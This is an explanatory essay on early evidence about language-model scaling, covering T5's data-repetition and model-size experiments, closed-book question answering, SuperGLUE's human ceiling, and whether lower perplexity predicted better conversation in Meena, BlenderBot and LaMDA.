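A small collection has to be repeated in a long training run, so the researchers tested how much repetition hurts. They trained a 220-million-parameter model on 34 billion tokens each time, but used smaller and smaller portions of C4 so that the text repeated more often. After 64 passes the SuperGLUE score was 72.03, no worse than with fresh text. It fell to 69.97 with 256 passes, 64.76 with 1,024 and 59.29 with 4,096. Loss on the training text also fell as repetition increased, which suggests that the model was memorizing it. The researchers warned that a larger model might memorize sooner, as NVIDIA's 8.3-billion-parameter model had apparently done that summer.

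Google trained the final T5 models for a million steps, each with 2,048 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 1 trillion tokens in total. That is nearly seven times as many as NVIDIA and Microsoft each used, and training the 11-billion-parameter model took about twice as much compute as training Turing-NLG. Google chose C4 partly to avoid repeating data, but it was probably too small for that. Google estimated that 16 GB of Wikipedia text held roughly 4.3 billion tokens. At that ratio C4 holds about 200 billion, so the models would have gone through it about five times, which should have done little harm.

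### Four times as much compute

Before training the largest models, the team asked how best to use four times as much compute. They started from a 220-million-parameter model trained on 34 billion tokens. They could train it for four times as many steps or use batches four times as large. They could also double both the model's size and the number of training steps, or make the model four times as big and keep the number of steps the same. The last option was an ensemble, which meant training four models separately and averaging their scores for each possible next token.

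| Use of the compute | SuperGLUE | SQuAD (exact match) | News summaries (ROUGE-2) | English–German (BLEU) | English–Romanian (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71.36 | 80.88 | 19.24 | 26.98 | 27.65 |
| 4× steps | 74.72 | 82.45 | 19.33 | 27.08 | 27.93 |
| 4× batch size | 74.64 | 82.52 | 19.42 | 27.07 | 27.84 |
| 2× size, 2× steps | 77.18 | 84.18 | 19.66 | 27.52 | 28.19 |
| 4× size | 78.04 | 83.86 | 19.73 | 27.47 | 28.10 |
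| Ensemble of four | 71.74 | 83.09 | 20.10 | 28.05 | 28.57 |

ROUGE and BLEU are automatic scores that measure how much a summary or translation overlaps with one written by a person.

Making the model bigger clearly improved SuperGLUE scores more than only training it longer. When the researchers trained the baseline ten times from different random starting points, its SuperGLUE scores had a standard deviation of about 0.4, so chance can't explain the gap of more than 3 points between a larger model and a longer run. The gap between 77.18 and 78.04 could easily be chance, and on SQuAD the order was reversed. The ensemble scored highest on news summaries and on translation into German and Romanian, but on SuperGLUE it was barely better than a single model.

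These options need different amounts of computation after training. Training a small model for longer doesn't increase the computation needed for each answer, whereas a bigger model needs more and an ensemble of four needs four times as much as one of its members. The experiment covers only one fourfold increase in compute, starting from a relatively small model. It was still a fair test of size, and fairer than comparing Turing-NLG with Megatron-LM, because one team chose the data, the training method and the compute budget.

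### From 60 million to 11 billion parameters

Raffel and colleagues then trained five sizes of T5 on a trillion tokens each. The results below are from the tasks' test sets, except for SQuAD, whose test server wasn't powerful enough to run the largest models.

| Parameters | SuperGLUE | SQuAD (exact match) | English–German (BLEU) | English–Romanian (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 63.3 | 79.10 | 26.7 | 26.8 |
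| 220 million | 76.2 | 85.44 | 30.9 | 28.0 |
| 770 million | 82.3 | 86.66 | 32.0 | 28.1 |
| 3 billion | 86.4 | 88.53 | 31.8 | 28.2 |
| 11 billion | 88.9 | 91.26 | 32.1 | 28.1 |
| Best earlier system | 84.6 | 90.1 | 33.8 | 38.5 |

The human score on SuperGLUE is 89.8. The 11-billion-parameter model set records on 18 of the 24 tasks the team counted, while the 3-billion-parameter model beat the earlier records on only a few. Most of the records therefore required the last fourfold increase in size.

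None of T5's 18 records was in translation. Growing the model from 220 million to 11 billion parameters raised its English–Romanian score by 0.1 points, which left it 10 points behind the best earlier system. T5's unlabelled text was all English, so the model had to learn Romanian from a fairly small set of translated sentences, and adding parameters did not make up for this. Competing systems made extra training pairs by translating text in the target language back into the source language.

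The five models differed mainly in size, but also in their mix of training data. The team mixed labelled tasks into pre-training and set the proportions by treating C4 as if it had 710,000 examples for the smallest model and 133 million for the largest. The smallest model therefore spent a much larger share of its training on labelled tasks. The researchers expected this to suit the models, since a large one is more likely to overfit a small labelled dataset, but it means that comparing the five models doesn't fully isolate the effect of size.

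They did run a control for the other changes they had made since the baseline. It compares three models with 220 million parameters each:

| Model | Pre-training tokens | SuperGLUE (validation set) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34 billion | 71.36 |
| Baseline, longer training | 1 trillion | 73.90 |
| T5-Base | 1 trillion | 75.64 |

T5-Base used a different method from the longer-trained baseline, including blanks that cover longer runs of tokens, labelled tasks in pre-training, and separate fine-tuning for each SuperGLUE task. These changes added 1.74 points on SuperGLUE and raised scores on all the other groups of tasks with no increase in size or tokens, so scale was not the only reason for T5's results.

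The control also gives some support for using larger models. In the four-times-compute experiment, the model with four times the baseline's parameters scored 78.04 on the same validation set after 34 billion tokens. It beat T5-Base even though it used the old method and roughly an eighth of the pre-training compute. A small model seems to gain little from most of the tokens in a trillion-token training run.

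In their conclusion, Raffel and colleagues called it unsurprising but important that larger models tend to do better, and thought scaling might stay promising because hardware keeps getting cheaper. But they also described large models as inconvenient, since people who have little labelled data, and so gain most from pre-training, often have little computing power as well. They therefore called for methods that get better results from cheaper models, such as training a small model to imitate a large one, sharing parameters between layers, or running only part of a network for each input. They also suspected that filling in blanks was an inefficient way to learn, and hoped that good results would not always require training on a trillion tokens of text.

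### Answering questions from memory

Most of T5's question-answering tests supplied a passage containing the answer. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, fine-tuned T5 on questions and answers without passages, so at test time it had to rely on what its parameters had stored. They called this closed-book question answering and tested T5 on Natural Questions and WebQuestions, which come from web searches, and TriviaQA, which comes from quiz leagues.

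| Parameters | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 25.9% | 27.9% | 29.1% |
| 770 million | 28.5% | 30.6% | 35.9% |
| 3 billion | 30.4% | 33.6% | 43.4% |
| 11 billion | 32.6% | 37.2% | 50.1% |
| 11 billion, extra pre-training | 34.8% | 40.8% | 60.5% |

On SuperGLUE, each increase in model size gained fewer points than the one before. On TriviaQA, the three increases gained 6.8, 7.5 and 6.7 points, or between 3.4 and 4.0 points per doubling in size, with no clear slowdown. Versions of T5 pre-trained only on unlabelled text showed the same pattern. Roberts and Raffel (2020), in *Exploring Transfer Learning with T5*, also reported that the T5 team had played against the largest model at pub trivia and lost.

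The extra pre-training in the last row used Wikipedia sentences with only names or dates blanked out. It added 10.4 points on TriviaQA, more than growing the model from 3 billion to 11 billion parameters did.

An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, apart from details such as capitals and punctuation. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers to Natural Questions that this scoring had marked wrong, and found that only 62% were actually wrong. The others were correct but phrased differently or missing from the reference list, or belonged to questions that nobody could answer without more context, such as who currently holds an office. After this correction, the model's accuracy was 57.8%. They also reported that the model made up plausible answers when it was unsure, and that there was no simple way to correct or delete a fact in its parameters.

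In August 2020, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, of Facebook and University College London, reported in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* that about a third of the test questions in Natural Questions were rewordings of training questions, which made the scores look too good. For example, the test set had a question about who plays Max's voice in *A Goofy Movie*, and the training set had one about who does Max's voice. The 11-billion-parameter T5 with extra pre-training correctly answered 77.2% of the reworded questions, 22.2% of the new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and 9.4% of those where both question and answer were new.

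A simple program that found the most similar training question and copied its answer scored 26.7% on Natural Questions, slightly more than the 220-million-parameter T5, so the small model's score doesn't prove that it learned many facts in pre-training. The large model had certainly learned some. BART, a much smaller encoder-decoder model, got just 0.8% of the entirely new questions right. But Lewis and colleagues tested only one size of T5, so it isn't clear how much of the steady gain from 220 million to 11 billion parameters came from knowledge learned in pre-training and how much from better memory of the fine-tuning questions.

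### Later tests of T5's shape and design

Like the 770-million-parameter version, the 11-billion-parameter T5 has 24 layers in the encoder, 24 in the decoder, and 1,024 numbers in each token's vector. Google put the additional parameters inside the layers, widening the middle of each feed-forward block from 4,096 to 65,536 numbers and raising the number of attention heads from 16 to 128. It chose this design for speed, because its processors are most efficient when they multiply large matrices.

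Another Google team tested whether this was a good way to enlarge a model. For *Scale Efficiently*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) trained more than 200 transformers of different shapes, mostly variations on T5. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 32 layers in each stack scored 79.87 on SuperGLUE, compared with 79.20 for the 11-billion-parameter shape, and needed less than half the computation. The two models scored almost the same on SQuAD and on GLUE, an older set of language tasks. The larger model was better at filling in blanks, with a loss of 1.43 against 1.50. For these models, pre-training loss depended mostly on size, consistent with OpenAI's scaling laws, while fine-tuned scores also depended heavily on shape.

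That doesn't mean Google could have matched T5-11B's results with a third of the parameters, because Tay and colleagues trained their models for about as long as the original baseline, which was far shorter than the trillion-token run. If they also kept the baseline's batch size, the 11-billion-parameter model was trained on only about 3 tokens per parameter, too few to show how well it could perform. They accepted that a very large model will beat a very small one whatever its shape, but objected to comparing models of similar size by parameter count alone.

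They recommended adding layers first. *The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) tested 30 models with up to 7 billion parameters and concluded nearly the opposite, that width should grow 2.8 times as fast as depth. Its 64-layer model had a loss 0.12 higher than a 32-layer model of about the same size. The studies conflict less than they seem to, because Fahim and Karim measured pre-training loss instead of fine-tuned scores, and by width they meant the length of each token's vector, which Google had not increased. By their formulas, the largest T5, with 14 times the compute of the 770-million-parameter model, should have had vectors about 2.5 times as long and a network 1.4 times as deep. Google changed neither, so T5-11B was probably a poor use of 11 billion parameters by either standard. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) cautions that conclusions about shape depend on the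 type of model and how it was trained.

In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) returned to the choice between the two kinds of model. They trained both, from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters, on 1.6 trillion tokens. They used modern components and had the encoder-decoder models predict continuations instead of filling in blanks. Loss fell at a similar rate as both kinds grew, but decoder-only models generally made better use of pre-training compute. Decoder-only models were also much better at tasks without fine-tuning, where one with 4 billion parameters far outperformed an 8-billion-parameter encoder-decoder with similar perplexity.

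Fine-tuning on a large collection of instructions closed this gap, and the encoder-decoder models took less compute to run. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) similarly reports that converting Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to an encoder-decoder improved its results after instruction tuning by about 7%, while using a similar amount of compute to run. Raffel and colleagues' preference for an encoder-decoder was therefore reasonable for a model they planned to fine-tune, though it was the wrong choice for a model meant to work without fine-tuning.

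The pre-training task matters too. PaLM, a decoder-only model that Google published in 2022, did surprisingly badly after fine-tuning. According to *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022), its 8-billion-parameter version averaged 83.4 on SuperGLUE's validation set and generally scored below the 770-million-parameter T5. A little more pre-training on a mixture of tasks that included filling in blanks raised the average to 86.1.

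### A test with little room left

*SuperGLUE* (2019) introduced a benchmark meant to be hard for machines, and BERT initially scored nearly 20 points below people on it. Within months, T5-11B was only 0.9 points behind. A reader in early 2020 could have taken this as proof that scaling worked or as a sign that it had little left to improve, and the scores aren't enough to decide between the two.

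The human score is an estimate, not the highest possible score. For most of the tasks, the benchmark's makers based it on just 100 test questions, with five paid workers voting on each answer. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, point out that the models had to answer the whole test set, and that some workers on the older tasks earned only $3.60 an hour. The near-tie was also an average of T5-11B's leads and deficits on different tasks. The model beat the human score by 6 points on one reading test, but got about 94% and 95% on two tasks where people had perfect scores.

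Some of the reference answers are also wrong. According to the passage in one example, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the reference answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is yes. A model that answered every question correctly would lose points on such examples, so the real maximum score is below 100 by an unknown amount.

That uncertainty matters because the maximum score determines whether T5's gains from size were fading. If the maximum is 100, each doubling in size removed 21% of the remaining errors between the two smallest models, then 15%, 13% and finally 10% between larger ones, so the gains were fading. If the maximum is 92, each doubling removed between 24% and 27% of the remaining distance to it across the whole range of sizes, so they weren't. The five scores fit both possibilities. Later results don't rule out a maximum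 of 92. After fine-tuning, the largest PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, was less than a point ahead of T5-11B on five of the eight tasks, according to scores that Declerck and colleagues collected.

T5-11B's high scores also depended on fine-tuning. *Towards Better Few-Shot and Finetuning Performance with Forgetful Causal Language Models* (2022) reports that T5-11B averaged 89.9 on the SuperGLUE validation set after fine-tuning, but only 52.5 in a zero-shot test. A decoder-only model with 1 billion parameters, trained on less than a fifth as many tokens, scored 55.6 without fine-tuning.

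Few-shot testing left much more room for improvement. In May 2020, Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE with 32 examples per task in its input. Fine-tuned T5 had scored about 17 points higher with a sixteenth of the parameters. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, but its average SuperGLUE score was still rising steadily with model size.

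## Did Meena show that lower perplexity means better conversation?

In Google's tests, versions of Meena with lower perplexity gave replies that people more often judged sensible and specific. The correlation was so strong that Google's researchers thought a chatbot might reach human level on this measure just by getting better at predicting text. But every version belonged to one family of models trained on one dataset. When Facebook compared two sizes of its own chatbot three months later, the larger one had lower perplexity, yet people liked it slightly less.

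### Why the result was a surprise

BLEU, which measures overlap with a human-written text, works badly for conversation because most remarks have many good replies. If someone asks "Do you like cats?", one person might answer that she has two, and another that he is allergic. If the first answer were the human-written one, the second would score almost zero. Adiwardana and colleagues cite studies from 2016 and 2017 in which BLEU and similar scores agreed poorly with people's ratings of chatbots. Developers therefore needed people to judge whether a new version was better.

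Perplexity is less prone to this failure than BLEU, although it also depends on a single human reply. BLEU scores only the reply the chatbot wrote, while perplexity measures how much probability the model gave to the person's reply, so a model that spreads its probability over several sensible answers gets some credit whichever one the person chose.

If lower perplexity reliably meant better conversation, developers could improve chatbots simply by reducing the training loss, for example with a larger network, because minimizing the loss also lowers perplexity. Older chatbots such as Mitsuku and Cleverbot relied on complex systems that people had built by hand over many years.

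### Two questions about each reply

Google trained Meena, a 2.6-billion-parameter model, to predict the next reply in a conversation from up to seven earlier turns, using 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. The best version reached a perplexity of 10.2 on test conversations.

Adiwardana and colleagues had people judge whether each reply made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. If a person says "I love tennis" and the chatbot answers "That's nice," the reply is sensible but not specific, because it would fit dozens of other remarks. "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" counts as both. A reply that makes no sense counts as neither. The sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) is the mean of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

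Google showed why the second question was needed by building a trivial bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a 762-million-parameter Microsoft chatbot that was plainly better at conversation. But none of the trivial bot's replies were specific, so its SSA was 35%. DialoGPT's SSA was 51%, because 39% of its replies were specific.

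Five crowd workers labelled each reply. They agreed on sensibleness 76% of the time and on specificity 66% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. The sensibleness figure implies that chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement. A single label is therefore weak evidence, but a percentage based on more than a thousand replies has a sampling error of only about one point.

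Google ran two kinds of test. In the static test, each model replied to the same 1,477 conversations of one to three turns. In the interactive test, people held 100 conversations with each chatbot about anything they liked. Each conversation lasted 14 to 28 turns, which gave at least 700 replies per model to label.

For comparison, Google employees chatted with each other. Raters found 97% of their remarks sensible, and their SSA was 86%, so about 75% of the remarks were specific. A chatbot could therefore match the human SSA by being more specific than people while making less sense.

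### An almost straight line

When Google plotted SSA against perplexity, the models fell close to a straight line. Adiwardana and colleagues reported an R² of 0.93 for the interactive test, meaning that a straight line accounts for 93% of the variation in SSA between the models, and 0.94 for the static test. Because the two tests agree, the correlation is unlikely to be a quirk of the 1,477 conversations Google had chosen.

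In the interactive test, the model with the lowest perplexity had an SSA of 72%. The full version of Meena, which used the same network with a refined method for selecting replies, reached 79%. The best rivals, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, both scored 56%.

Google's comparison of Meena with other chatbots was less controlled than its comparison of Meena models with each other. Crowd workers talked to Meena, but Google employees talked to Mitsuku and to XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot. Most of the XiaoIce testers shared one account, which interfered with the profile XiaoIce builds of each user. Microsoft had not released the program that DialoGPT used to choose its replies, so Google wrote its own from the published description. These problems could have lowered the other chatbots' scores, but they don't affect the correlation among Meena models.

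SSA also agreed well with a more direct measure. In another static test, Adiwardana and colleagues asked raters whether each reply looked like something a person might say. Across the chatbots, R² between these answers and SSA was 0.96.

### What the correlation left open

Google's Meena models differed in their number of layers and attention heads, their number of training steps, and whether they used an ordinary transformer or a modified one found by automated search. A model trained for too few steps will be bad at both predicting text and conversing. Including such models makes a strong correlation between perplexity and human ratings more likely, but it provides little evidence about how two fully trained models of different sizes would compare. NVIDIA's series of Reddit chatbots showed perplexity falling as models grew, and Google's results linked perplexity to human ratings, but neither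 company had published a clean test of whether people preferred the larger of two otherwise similar chatbots.

All the models also learned from the same conversations, and Google measured perplexity on more text of the same kind. Lower perplexity therefore meant a better imitation of people on social media. Lower perplexity may be a good guide to better conversation when the training text stays the same, but a developer who switched to more careful or friendlier text could improve the conversation and make perplexity on social-media text worse.

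Google's hope of reaching the human score required extending the line well beyond the data. The models covered a narrow range of perplexities, and the best of them scored 14 points below people. Adiwardana and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether the trend would continue at lower perplexities. Perplexity can also fall only so far, because nobody can predict exactly what another person will say next.

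Choosing replies differently raised SSA without changing perplexity, which stayed at 10.2 because the network's parameters stayed the same. Google's program drew 20 candidate replies at random, according to the model's probabilities, and kept the most probable one. Using 20 candidates instead of one raised SSA by about 10 points. Google then changed how the program drew the candidates, which raised the score from 72% to 74%, and added a filter against repetitive replies, which raised it to 79%. Together, these changes raised SSA by about 17 points, more than the gap between the 72% model and people.

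SSA also leaves out much of what people want from a chatbot, with no separate score for safety or usefulness. Google told raters to mark factually wrong replies as not making sense, but asked them to rely on common sense, so a false statement that sounded right could pass. When Meena was asked why it liked the ocean, one of its candidate replies was that it had moved to Hawaii a year earlier and was studying marine biology. That answer would be sensible and specific if a person gave it, but it can't be true of a chatbot.

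### Facebook's larger chatbot was no more engaging

In April 2020, Facebook researchers used human raters to test whether larger chatbots converse better. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) described BlenderBot, which they trained in versions with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters. The 2.7-billion-parameter version roughly copied Meena's design. The researchers pre-trained the models on Reddit discussions, then fine-tuned them on smaller sets of conversations in which paid workers talked about themselves, showed empathy or discussed a topic from Wikipedia.

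Raters read two whole conversations side by side and answered questions such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", rather than labelling single replies. Google had not released Meena, so Facebook used the conversations Google had published. The perplexities below are averages over the four fine-tuning datasets. The smallest model used a different vocabulary, so its perplexity can't be compared with the others.

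| BlenderBot version | Perplexity | Preferred to Meena for a long conversation | Sounded more human than Meena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million, fine-tuned | not comparable | 61% | 59% |
| 2.7 billion, pre-trained only | 13.71 | 53% | 56% |
| 2.7 billion, fine-tuned, no minimum length | 8.98 | 50% | 46% |
| 2.7 billion, fine-tuned, at least 20 tokens | 8.98 | 75% | 65% |
| 9.4 billion, fine-tuned, at least 20 tokens | 8.59 | 67% | 66% |

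The 9.4-billion-parameter model had lower perplexity than the 2.7-billion-parameter one both before and after fine-tuning. On the Reddit text, the larger model scored 12.2 and the smaller one 13.3. Yet the larger model did worse against Meena on the question about long conversations and almost the same on the one about sounding human. When Facebook compared the two directly, raters chose the smaller model 56% of the time. Roller and colleagues concluded that perplexity and engagingness were not related in a straightforward way, and wrote that future work should try to understand the result.

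The result is too weak to show that the larger model was worse. Facebook used about 140 comparisons per pair in its preliminary tests. With that many, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 56 to 44 about one time in six, even if raters had no preference. Facebook had also chosen the minimum reply length and other settings by testing the 2.7-billion-parameter model, and those settings may have suited the larger one less well. Still, more than tripling the parameters brought no visible benefit, which is not what one would expect from the Meena correlation.

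How BlenderBot chose its replies mattered far more than this increase in size. It used beam search, which keeps the ten most probable partial replies, extends each by a token, and again keeps the ten most probable. Every additional token multiplies a reply's probability by a number below 1, so this method favours short replies. Requiring replies of at least 20 tokens raised BlenderBot's score against Meena from 50% to 75%, although its parameters, and therefore its perplexity, stayed the same.

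BlenderBot probably beat Meena partly because its replies were longer. Without the minimum length, BlenderBot's replies averaged 9.5 tokens, close to Meena's 10.4, and raters had no overall preference between the two. With the minimum, BlenderBot's replies averaged 21.3 tokens, compared with 18.0 for people talking to each other.

Fine-tuning also helped, and in this case lower perplexity did come with better human ratings. It lowered the 2.7-billion-parameter model's average perplexity from 13.71 to 8.98 and raised its score against Meena from 53% to 75%. Even the 90-million-parameter model beat Meena after fine-tuning, although Meena was about 30 times its size.

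Perplexity was misleading again when Facebook added a second system that looked up a human-written reply and gave it to the model as a suggestion. In the 90-million-parameter model, the suggestions raised average perplexity slightly, from 13.76 to 14.16. When neither version had a minimum reply length, people significantly preferred the version with suggestions.

Other researchers reproduced the main result. In *LEGOEval* (2021), a paper introducing software for such comparisons, raters preferred the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot to Meena 72% of the time in 114 comparisons. This confirms how people judged the published conversations but can't correct any bias in how Google collected or selected them. Roller and colleagues pointed out that Google had removed some toxic conversations from the published set, and that the people talking to Meena, some of whom greeted it by name, had known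 which chatbot it was.

Facebook's raters also compared Meena's conversations with conversations between Google employees, and preferred the human ones 72% of the time. The difference had looked much smaller on SSA, where Meena scored 79% and people scored 86%.

BlenderBot won 49% of the votes against people on the same test, but Roller and colleagues did not think its conversation was close to human. The chats were short and mostly stayed on easy topics such as hobbies and pets. The bot said "do you have" 110 times in 100 conversations, while people said it 6 times in a similar amount of conversation, a difference that a rater who saw one conversation at a time would hardly notice.

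### LaMDA and the limits of size

Google returned to the question with LaMDA, a later family of chatbots with 2 billion, 8 billion and 137 billion parameters. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) used Meena's 1,477 short conversations to measure sensibleness and specificity, and scored safety and groundedness separately. Safety is the percentage of replies that broke none of Google's rules against harmful or biased content, in conversations where people had often tried to provoke bad replies. Among replies that made claims about the outside world, groundedness is the percentage whose claims raters could support from authoritative sources. The SSA column below is the average of the published sensibleness and specificity scores.

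| Model | Sensible | Specific | SSA | Safe | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, pre-trained | 76.6% | 46.5% | 61.6% | 84.8% | 45.0% |
| 8 billion, pre-trained | 79.1% | 46.5% | 62.8% | 87.5% | 47.1% |
| 137 billion, pre-trained | 80.2% | 49.8% | 65.0% | 88.0% | 57.9% |
| 2 billion, fine-tuned | 81.8% | 74.8% | 78.3% | 93.8% | 53.0% |
| 8 billion, fine-tuned | 88.0% | 77.4% | 82.7% | 93.5% | 64.6% |
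| 137 billion, fine-tuned | 92.3% | 79.0% | 85.7% | 95.2% | 73.2% |

Without fine-tuning, increasing the model's size from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters raised SSA by only about 3.5 points. The largest model also trained on about six times as many tokens as the smallest and used roughly 400 times the compute. The comparison tested size and training, not perplexity directly, but the largest model almost certainly predicted text much better.

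LaMDA's pre-trained 137-billion-parameter model scored below Meena's 72%. The comparison is rough because Meena's score came from free conversations, and LaMDA's raters could answer "maybe", which did not count as a yes. Also, only half of LaMDA's pre-training text was conversation. The rest included Wikipedia, other web pages and text from programming sites, and a model can lower its loss on such a mixture without becoming much better at small talk.

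Groundedness improved more with size, by about 13 points, perhaps because larger models can memorize more facts. That fits T5's results on questions without a passage. Safety rose by 2.7 points between the two smaller models and then by only 0.5. Thoppilan and colleagues had expected safety to benefit little, because pre-training teaches a model to match its training text, which contained both safe and unsafe remarks. Predicting rude replies more accurately lowers a model's perplexity without making it better to talk to.

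Fine-tuning made a much larger difference. Paid workers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, and others labelled the replies as sensible, specific and interesting. Google trained the same network to predict these labels, along with a safety label. When LaMDA answered someone, it wrote several candidates, discarded those it predicted to be unsafe, and ranked the others by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

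where each P is the probability it gave to a favourable label. Meena had picked its most probable candidate, while LaMDA picked the one it predicted people would rate most highly. Google also taught LaMDA to check its statements with a search system, a calculator and a translator.

After fine-tuning, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 13 points higher on SSA than the pre-trained model with 137 billion. The pre-trained models' sensibleness rose about 2 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, a pre-trained model would need about a million times as many parameters to match the 92.3% of the largest fine-tuned model. Thoppilan and colleagues said more cautiously that it might take a model several orders of magnitude larger.

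Size still helped when combined with fine-tuning. From the smallest fine-tuned model to the largest, SSA rose by about 7 points, twice the gain without fine-tuning, and groundedness rose by 20 points.

Some of the improvement in SSA came from training the models on the same questions used in the test. But fine-tuning also improved usefulness, which Google had not trained for directly. Google had the models play Mount Everest and answer questions about the mountain. Raters found that 85% of the pre-trained model's replies suited the role, but only 18% were helpful, meaning both correct and useful. For example, when someone asked how tall it was, the pre-trained model replied that the person was probably not worthy of such information, which was specific and in character but didn't answer the question. After fine-tuning, 65% of replies were helpful.

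Factual errors could also be hard to spot. In one conversation, LaMDA's first draft reply praised the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne and said she had inspired Miró. Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that Gascoigne held her first solo shows only in the early 1970s, after Miró's active years had ended. The search step led LaMDA to replace the claim with one about her practice of Japanese flower arrangement.

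### Does pre-training loss predict the finished chatbot?

Developers now train most chatbots extensively after pre-training, which can worsen their perplexity on ordinary text. *BehaviorBox* (2025) compared Meta's Llama-2-7B with its chat version. The chat version had a perplexity more than 4 points higher, but it predicted conversational phrases better. Comparing finished chatbots by perplexity would therefore penalize some of the changes that make them useful. A fairer version of Google's idea is that perplexity after pre-training predicts how good the model will be once it is fully trained.

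Among models of the same size, lower perplexity can be a poor guide to which will perform better after fine-tuning. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) made 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, varying the training text and the pre-training task. They fine-tuned every version and compared all 1,225 possible pairs. Random guessing would pick the better version in 50% of pairs, but the one with lower perplexity was better in only 33% on commonsense questions, and in 38% and 35% on two kinds of factual question answering.

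The likely reason is that some versions had learned to fill in blanks, as T5 did, while others had learned to predict the next token. Ordinary perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, but learning to fill in blanks can prepare a model better for fine-tuning. When Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity on blanks instead, it identified the better model in 61% to 70% of pairs. They accepted that ordinary perplexity tracks improvement when models get larger. Meena's models had much more in common than these 50 versions, which helps explain why perplexity worked so well for Google.

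Pre-training loss was a better guide in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which studied models after reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good answers. Models with lower pre-training loss consistently did better on reasoning tasks after this training, and the pattern became more regular with more of it. The result may not carry over to conversation, which seldom has a correct answer the way a reasoning problem usually does.

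Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, studied open-ended tasks closer to what people want from a chatbot, such as giving medical advice, following complicated instructions and creative writing. For each request, they had one AI model write a good answer and a similar answer with deliberate faults, and a second model check both against written criteria. They then counted how often a pre-trained model gave the good answer a higher probability than the faulty one. Across 16 models, this score had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the models' quality after post-training. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests correlated only weakly with that quality.

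This method still uses the probabilities that a model learned in pre-training, but it compares good answers with bad ones instead of measuring how well the model predicts ordinary text. Larger models usually did better. In Google's Gemma 3 series, the average score rose from 45.4% with 4 billion parameters to 61.8% with 27 billion. But Qwen3-4B, a newer model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 53.5%, while the older and larger Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.4%. The smaller model also did better after Li and colleagues gave both the same reinforcement learning on medical questions.

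## How strong was the combined evidence by March 2020?

By March 2020 there was good evidence that transformers predict text better as they grow, at least up to 17 billion parameters, and that larger ones perform better after fine-tuning, at least up to 11 billion. The evidence that better prediction leads to better conversation was weaker, because it came from one team at Google. The four models' results provided almost no evidence of what a model with 100 billion parameters could do without fine-tuning.

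### Four claims about scaling

"Scaling works" can mean at least four things:

- Loss keeps falling as models get larger.
- Models with lower loss get better scores after fine-tuning.
- Models with lower loss behave in ways that people rate more highly.
- A model with around 100 billion parameters has useful abilities without fine-tuning.

A researcher could expect loss to keep falling and still doubt that a model would ever be useful without fine-tuning. The table shows how directly each experiment tested each claim.

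| Experiment | Loss falls with size | Better fine-tuned scores | Higher human ratings | Useful without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, decoder-only | Direct: three sizes, same text | Not tested | Not tested | Weak: predicting single words |
| Megatron-LM, BERT-style | Direct, for filling in blanks: three sizes | Direct: the same three models | Not tested | Not tested |
| T5 | Little: Google published task scores | Direct for size, indirect for loss: five sizes | Not tested | Not tested |
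| Meena | Weak: size varied along with other settings | Not tested | Direct for loss, weak for size | Weak: conversation only |
| Turing-NLG | Direct: extends NVIDIA's series | Weak: compared only with different systems | Weak: compared with an older type of network | Weak: single words and a few sample answers |

NVIDIA's BERT-style models provide the clearest evidence linking loss to fine-tuned scores, because Shoeybi and colleagues measured both in the same three networks. Scores rose with size on all five tasks, though sometimes only slightly. Accuracy on QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, went from 92.3% to 92.7%. They fine-tuned each model from five random starting points and used the median score, which makes luck a less likely explanation for the gains. The largest model also beat RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT, which were trained on two or three times as many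 tokens. But the larger model always had the lower loss, so these results can't separate the effect of lower loss from any other benefit of size.

T5's gains from scale varied widely by task. Its average on the older GLUE tasks rose with every increase in size, from 77.4 with 60 million parameters to 90.3 with 11 billion, according to Raffel and colleagues. On QQP, accuracy rose only from 88.0% to 90.6%. On COPA, a set of two-choice questions about causes and effects, it rose from 46.0%, slightly worse than guessing, to 94.8%. A different choice of tasks would therefore have made scaling look better or worse.

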